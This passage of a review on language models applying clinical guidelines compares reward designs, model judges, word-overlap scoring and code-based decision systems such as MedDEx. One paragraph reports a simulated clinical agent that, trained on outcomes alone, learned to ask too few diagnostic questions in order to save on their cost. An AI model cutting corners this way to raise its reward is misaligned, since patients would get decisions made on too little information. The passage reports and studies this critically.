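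MedGuideX offers evidence against rewarding the path. When Shen and colleagues added a model judge's score for consistency with the guideline to their reward, average accuracy fell from 58.9 to 56.2 percent, and it fell on all four benchmarks. They added that score whether or not the answer was right, which may explain the difference from GUIDER. Neither study tested this by training the same model with and without the condition that the answer be right. The judge also sometimes had to use a recommendation that the program had picked by word overlap, which may have been the wrong one.

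#### Weak points in the measurement

GUIDER gives less credit to alternative paths than its design suggests. A candidate that covers none of the annotated path has s = 0 and contributes nothing, so a valid but quite different path gets little credit. The adherence score has the same bias, since the judge compares every flow with one annotated path. Using four candidates instead of one raised accuracy from 77.1 to 82.5, but part of the gain might come from averaging over more candidates, which makes the reward less noisy.

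Bhatt and Zitnik warn that counting shared words can miss clinically equivalent statements. It can also reward opposite ones. The program drops common words and any word of one or two characters, so "no distant metastases" and "distant metastases" become identical. "Good performance status" and "poor performance status" share two of their four distinct words. So do "poor performance status" and "ECOG performance status 3", which mean nearly the same thing.

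They also caution that a model trained this way can write fluent recommendations that are wrong or out of date. A new edition of a cancer guideline would require new annotated paths and retraining. Because several of their measures rely on a model judge, those scores show agreement with reference answers and are weak evidence of clinical safety. In CancerGUIDE, Unell and colleagues computed the overlap between paths directly, because a model judge's variability can distort comparisons between models, and they scored the final treatment separately. When Bhatt and Zitnik tested GUIDER on CancerGUIDE, a model judge gave its recommendations an average of 2.4 out of 5, where 2 means "weakly related" and 3 means "partially supported".

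### What to ask, and when to stop

Weighting the outcome can make a small network predict diabetes more often for women under rule 1, but it doesn't control the reason for the prediction. The network could reach the same probability from a woman's age. Rewarding the reasoning path can favour the answer that cites her BMI and glucose. It can also teach behaviour that a single prediction doesn't contain, such as which test to order next.

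Murphy and Saenz (2026), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning for Multi-Turn Clinical Agents*, tested this on simulated patients. The model can ask about one finding at a time, at a cost of 0.03 per question, before it chooses an action. In a simulated emergency work-up, the best possible strategy asks about 3.9 questions. Training on the final result alone raised the average score from 0.251 to 0.285, but the number of questions fell from 2.5 to 1.8. The model had learned to save on questions. (It also did worse on high-risk patients, but the test set had only two.)

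Murphy and Saenz then added a credit during training, equal to λ times the drop in uncertainty after each question, but left it out of the test score. The average test score rose to 0.313, with an average of 2.1 questions. The right λ depended on the task. In a second simulation, of blood thinner dosing, a useful question reduced uncertainty by about 0.33 units, so the credit exceeds the 0.03 penalty for asking it once λ is above about 0.09 (0.03 / 0.33).

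| λ | Questions asked (best strategy: 2.8) | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.4 | −0.012 |
| 0.03 | 1.2 | −0.010 |
| 0.1 | 2.7 | −0.036 |
| 0.2 | 4.1 | −0.091 |

At λ = 0.1 the model asked roughly as many questions as it should, but it scored lower than without the credit. Raising α in the diabetes networks involves a similar tradeoff between procedure and measured results. The simulations reward reducing uncertainty rather than agreeing with a guideline, but a developer who rewards guideline paths also has to choose how strong to make the reward.

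### Leaving the rules to ordinary code

Training teaches a model to imitate rules that a program could run exactly, so MedDEx, the system in *More Reasoning Is Not Always Better* (Lu, Guo and colleagues, 2026), divides the work between a language model and ordinary code. The language model reads the patient's record and fills in a fixed list of values, such as tumour size and earlier treatments. The code computes the cancer stage from these values and follows the guideline's decision tree to a treatment scenario, so it makes the decision itself instead of checking a finished prediction as a filter would. The language model then writes the treatment plan, using only the part of the guideline for that scenario.

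On MEGA-CDP, a benchmark of 7,458 cases that scores both the path and the conclusion, MedDEx agreed with the reference conclusion 96.3 percent of the time, compared with 83.7 percent for the best method that left the decision to the same language model. On MedGUIDE the gap was under half a percentage point, partly because the rules often leave several options open and the language model has to choose between them.

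Better prompts did not make the language model as accurate as the code. Lu and colleagues gave both the same patient values and the correct cancer stage, and had each pick one of nine lung cancer scenarios. The model's choice matched the treating clinician's plan in 38.3 percent of cases when the prompt listed only the scenarios, and in 59.5 percent when it also included the rules for entering them. With step-by-step reasoning the model matched in 58.3 percent of cases, and adding nine worked examples lowered this to 35.4 percent. The code matched in 79.9 percent. Nearly all of the difference between the model and the code came from patients whose cancer had spread, for whom the code checks several conditions in a fixed order.

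The code is only as good as the values it receives. Lu and colleagues left it unchanged and removed, one after another, the steps that prepare its inputs:

| Inputs to the code | Scenario matches the clinician's plan |
|---|---|
| Full system | 67.0% |
| Without the program that calculates the stage | 65.3% |
| Also without a separate reading of the record for staging | 54.5% |
| Also without the fixed list of values (free-text summary instead) | 24.7% |

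With a free-text summary, the same correct rules gave the clinician's scenario for only a quarter of the patients. The fixed list of values also helped most in a separate test, raising agreement on the final plan by about 9 points, compared with about 2 for calculating the stage in code.

Even the full system got the exact stage right for only 26.9 percent of patients. Many staging errors don't change the scenario, though, which depends on broad distinctions such as whether the cancer has spread. A mismatch with a clinician also isn't always an error by the code, because a fixed program inferred each clinician's scenario from keywords in the written plan, and clinicians sometimes depart from guidelines for good reasons.

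Lu and colleagues prompted three small language models and trained none, so their study doesn't settle whether code works better than training. In *Guideline-Based Medical Reasoning in LLMs*, Staniek, Sokolov and Riezler (2025) fine-tuned an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on worked-out calculations of scores for intensive care patients. The model then applied the rules almost perfectly to new patients. For the SAPS-II score, every total it calculated followed correctly from the steps before it, compared with 53 percent for the same model given only a prompt and an example.

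Staniek and colleagues want a model that can learn a hospital's own unwritten exceptions from doctors' corrections. They do not propose it as a replacement for a calculator. However, they simulated the corrections, and the exceptions the model learned came from a fixed scheme.

Their model did worse when it had to predict a patient's measurements for the next 24 hours. Early warning requires this prediction because the definition of sepsis they used depends on a rise in an organ failure score. As in MedDEx, applying the rule was then no longer the hard part. A fair comparison would give a model trained like MedGuideX or GUIDER the same patient values as the code, but nobody seems to have run one.
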